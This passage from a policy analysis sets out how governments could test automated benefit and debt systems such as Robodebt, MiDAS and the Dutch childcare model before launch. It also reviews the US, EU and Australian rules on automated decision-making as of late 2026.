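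The tester could have checked MiDAS with an invented claimant who reported her wages honestly, moved house and never saw the questionnaire. She misled nobody, so the system should not find fraud, but MiDAS would have.

Invented people have tidy records, so these tests would not have found the faxes that MiDAS could not open. They are also little use for testing how a system chooses whom to investigate. Dutch law, for example, set out who could receive childcare benefit but not which families to investigate, so it gave no correct answer to test against.

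### Replaying old cases

The agency can run the component on past cases whose correct answers it knows from payslips, employers or appeal rulings. Before Robodebt, the department could have taken 300 files in which staff had obtained employers' pay records, given the formula only the yearly totals, and compared the resulting debts with those staff had calculated. At two hours a file, this would have taken one person about four months. The department already had an estimate of the overall error, but this test would have shown how much the error varied from person to person.

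Michigan did something like a replay by accident when an employee typed Hyon Pak's old answers into MiDAS. If staff had done this before launch with a few dozen old questionnaires, they would have seen the fault in the logic trees.

Replaying past claims through the Dutch model would have made it look more accurate than it was, because the known answers came from the same staff whose judgements it was trained on. A fair test would have required claims that the office had picked at random and judged carefully.

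An agency that uses a language model also has to repeat the replay regularly, because the supplier can change the model without warning.

### Running it in shadow mode

Running the Dutch model in shadow mode first would have been the best check, because the office could have noticed it selecting foreign parents more often than others before any family had to wait for its money.

Testing in shadow mode would have been a weaker check on Robodebt and MiDAS, because software in shadow mode sends no letters and both systems did much of their harm by treating a failure to reply as evidence.

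The agency must also test the version it will launch. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, used since late 2025 to set older people's level of home care, shows why. The health department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that led to changes in its algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that this work used earlier versions of the tool and took place under earlier legislation (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Officials told a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout (Aged Care Guide, 2026). The department's and the officials' statements can both be true if the trials covered the questions but not the final scoring.

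### Piloting it on a few people

A pilot sends letters to real people, so it can show who doesn't answer. Most people in Robodebt's 2015 pilots never made contact. Staff could have asked the employers of 50 of them for fortnightly pay figures and found out how many owed nothing, but the department expanded the scheme instead.

Before a pilot, the agency should therefore set a limit beyond which it will not launch. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare score after a disappointing pilot. The agency should not collect money during the pilot, because the participants did not agree to have their wages docked.

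Pilots tend to miss faults that are rare or slow to appear. If an error affects one person in 5,000, a pilot of 1,000 people has an 82% chance of missing it. A two-month pilot of MiDAS would probably have ended before collectors took anyone's tax refund, and it could not have shown whether a risk score would still work after several years.

### Letting someone refuse

Robodebt's online system went live while Scott Britton, the official who had resisted the launch, was on leave. An agency can guard against this by requiring one named official to approve the launch in writing. Anyone who overrules that official should have to do so in writing.

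An official from the department responsible for the law would have been a better person to sign off Robodebt than Mark Withnell, who wanted its savings. But Withnell misled that department about averaging. Whoever signs therefore needs to see the full test results, because a summary can leave out the problem. Even these safeguards would not have helped the Dutch families much, because few senior officials would have refused to apply a rule that the courts upheld.

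### Which systems do the rules cover?

Many of the newer rules apply only to AI, which usually means software that learned from data. Robodebt's formula and MiDAS's logic trees did not learn from data, so a government could comply with an AI law and still build either system.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's 2016 unemployment law | In force | Fraud penalties, whatever kind of software flags the case | Judges, when people appeal |
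| US Department of Labor guidance | In force | Overpayments and fraud in state unemployment insurance | The department |
| US food assistance memorandum, February 2025 | In force | Machine learning that states use to assess cases | The federal Food and Nutrition Service |
| White House memorandum on AI, April 2025 | In force | High-impact AI in federal agencies | The agencies, overseen by the White House budget office |
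| EU AI Act | Duties for public benefits start on 2 December 2027 | AI, but not rules written entirely by people | National authorities |
| Australian automated decisions bill | Before parliament | Significant automated action by federal bodies | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, if it passes |

### Unemployment insurance in the United States

Michigan's legislature passed *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) in December 2016, while lawsuits over MiDAS were under way. The law forbids penalizing claimants or employers based on a "computer identified discrepancy" unless someone at the agency has examined evidence of a deliberate violation (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, 2016). In February 2017 the agency signed a settlement that made its new practices binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined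 fraud cases*, 2017).

The law corrects the worst feature of MiDAS, but it has two gaps. It requires a person to examine the evidence, but Michigan's investigators had approved thousands of findings that the state later reversed. It also restricts penalties but not ordinary overpayment claims. The current text of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act*, in force since 17 July 2026, lets the agency recover overpaid benefits with interest from a claimant's wages, tax refunds or later benefits.

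The US Department of Labor sent all states a guidance letter in 2015 on claimants' rights when agencies recover overpayments. The letter's background section describes the department's campaign against an "unacceptably high" rate of improper payments, so the department was urging states to find more errors while warning them against certain methods of finding them.

In a later set of questions and answers, the US Department of Labor says that when a data match produces a "hit", a state may not decide the case or recover money until someone has independently verified the hit and established the facts. Even if the match uses wage records that the employer supplied, the state must verify the weekly earnings with the employer, or make reasonable attempts to do so. It must also contact the claimant and give them a chance to respond.

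These rules would have prohibited Michigan's routine income spreading, because a quarterly total does not show what a claimant earned each week. They apply equally to a fixed formula, a risk score and a language model. The phrase "reasonable attempts" weakens them, because a state can apparently proceed when its letters go unanswered, and the guidance would not help a claimant whose address was out of date.

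The department does enforce its position, but its formal finding against Michigan came only after the automatic fraud findings had stopped.

### Food assistance and federal agencies

States must get approval from the Food and Nutrition Service, the part of the US agriculture department that oversees food assistance, before using machine learning on food assistance cases. The service set out its requirements in a memorandum of 24 February 2025, which the ACLU of Michigan summarises. The state must explain how the tool will affect access to the programme, staff duties, security and privacy. It must also describe how it will monitor the tool's accuracy and how it can audit an individual action if someone appeals.

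That covers much of what was missing from MiDAS, and the service can refuse approval before any harm occurs. But a state can describe a monitoring plan without meeting any standard, and the ACLU's summary mentions no maximum error rate. The public also can't easily find out whether a state has complied, which is why the ACLU asked Michigan for its application. Michigan says it tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", which few people would take to mean an AI system.

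Federal agencies have separate rules. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told them to apply a set of minimum practices to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to important services. Before use, an agency must:

- test the system under conditions close to real use;
- assess its likely impact, including a review by people who did not build it;
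- get a signature from the official who accepts the remaining risk.

After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who run it, provide human oversight and offer people an appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

Requiring a signature comes close to having a named person who can refuse approval. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices, for example if following it would seriously obstruct critical operations, and limited pilots can be exempt. The memorandum does not apply to state agencies, so it would not cover Michigan's or Nevada's food assistance tools. Its definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

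### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Its developers must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep logs and technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. An agency using it must assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained staff to oversee it, monitor it, and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. Those people may ask for an explanation of its role.

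These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use by that December date, unless they change the design significantly. France's new family benefits score, introduced in January 2026, may therefore have more than four years before it must comply. National authorities will enforce the Act, and each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies.

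The Dutch childcare model would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's exemption for preparatory work, which might otherwise cover choosing files for staff to review, does not apply to systems that profile people. A check for bias in the model's training data could have exposed the years of one-sided investigations that produced it.

Data protection law already covers fixed rules as well as AI. It bans decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applies, such as a national law that allows them with safeguards. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) notes that the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to a real explanation of such decisions, and that a complex description of the algorithm is not enough.

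Stewart proposes a right to rerun a decision with different inputs, so that people can test it for themselves without anyone having to publish the code. The worker in the first Robodebt example could have entered the date the job ended and seen the $5,850 debt fall to zero.

### Australia after the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The framework would include plain-language explanations, a clear way to seek review, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. The Commission also wanted a body to monitor and audit these decisions. More than three years later, Australia has neither the framework nor the body.

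The Commission asked the government only to "consider" reform, so years of consultation do not strictly contradict its recommendation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Tim Ayres, the industry minister, promised a code of practice that would keep a responsible person in every chain of decisions (The Nightly, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*). These plans put no new duties on agencies.

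The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, states that a system making a decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. Officials must work out early whether a proposal involves such a system and consult the Attorney-General's Department if it needs authority. The rule helps only if officials ask for a new law. Robodebt's designers marked legislation as unnecessary, so their proposal would never have reached the drafters.

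Agencies also disclose little about the automation they already use. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by Australia's information commissioner (OAIC), examined the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. All 23 published the general information that the freedom of information scheme calls for, but only four (17%) disclosed their use of automated decisions.

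Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It would require a risk assessment before an agency automates a significant decision, an explanation for the people affected, and a way for staff to override high-risk systems. It would generally bar agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems.

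The bill would cover Robodebt because it applies to automation of any kind. Its ban on unlawful automation would add little by itself, since Robodebt was already unlawful. The risk assessment and audits would matter more, because they could reveal a legal problem before thousands of people receive debt notices.

In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions. They were constituents who took part in her consultation, so they may not represent Australians in general. Her bill has little chance of passing without the government's support, and no stages have been recorded since the day she introduced it.

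### The aged care algorithm

The dispute over home care assessments shows what a legal-authority check can miss. As far as the public record shows, the assessment tool has no learned component. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), describes it as a rules-based algorithm that sorts older people into funding levels. The tool also appears to have the written authority that Robodebt lacked. According to internal emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials must set the level using the method in the rules made under the Aged Care Act.

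That authority is the problem, because the law gives assessors no power to override the tool's result. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that providers and consumer groups say the tool gives some people too little care, and that the industry body Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples. These examples show that the tool probably makes errors, but not how often.

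In July 2026 the Senate, the upper house of parliament, passed a bill to let assessors override the tool. On 18 August it agreed, without a recorded vote, to a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool and replace it with a tested one. The Australian Greens, who proposed the motion, quote its description of the tool as "untested" and "structurally flawed" in their press release *Labor humiliation* (2026). Such a motion expresses the Senate's opinion and does not change the law.

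The Ombudsman reported in October that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not met the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The department published information about the algorithm that month, but the Ombudsman was unsure whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody yet has a reliable error rate.

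The Australian government plans to introduce a review route for exceptional cases in its aged care algorithm from January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm should report in the first half of that year. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney objects that the change will help only when a result is "clearly incorrect". *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee was still calling for a law to allow overrides in late November.

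Disability groups fear the same thing will happen in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians and is introducing automated tools to decide eligibility and support. In *PWDA welcomes Senate rejection of automated aged care assessments*, People with Disability Australia warns the government not to repeat its aged care mistakes.

### Do the checks cost too much?

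Agencies have reason to worry about cost and delay. The aged care department argues that its funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, for an average of 53.5 days, and every extra review could lengthen the queue. But if one result in ten needed an hour of a senior assessor's time, reviews for everyone in the queue would take about 11,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. That is a small cost for a national programme, provided it can find enough senior assessors.

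Delay also means lost savings. Robodebt's budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, or about A$28 million a month. Three months of testing would have delayed at most A$85 million of that, even if the forecast had been right. The two later settlements cost A$587 million in compensation, on top of the refunds.

Deciding how long to test a component is harder when it would help people sooner. Suppose an AI tool that reads payslips would cut the wait for unemployment benefit from four weeks to two. A three-month test would make everyone who claims during those months wait two extra weeks. An agency could shorten the test for decisions that pay people, and let the tool approve straightforward claims while staff handle every refusal. The agency may later recover money it pays by mistake, but it cannot undo two weeks in which a family went without food. When software accuses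 people or takes money from them, claimants lose nothing if the agency waits three months for the evidence.

Agencies also object to the paperwork, and lawmakers have listened. The White House memorandum allows waivers, the EU postponed its duties partly because technical standards were not ready, and Chaney (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, promises "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements". Matching the checks to the stakes is sensible, because a tool that sorts letters needs fewer checks than one that stops payments.
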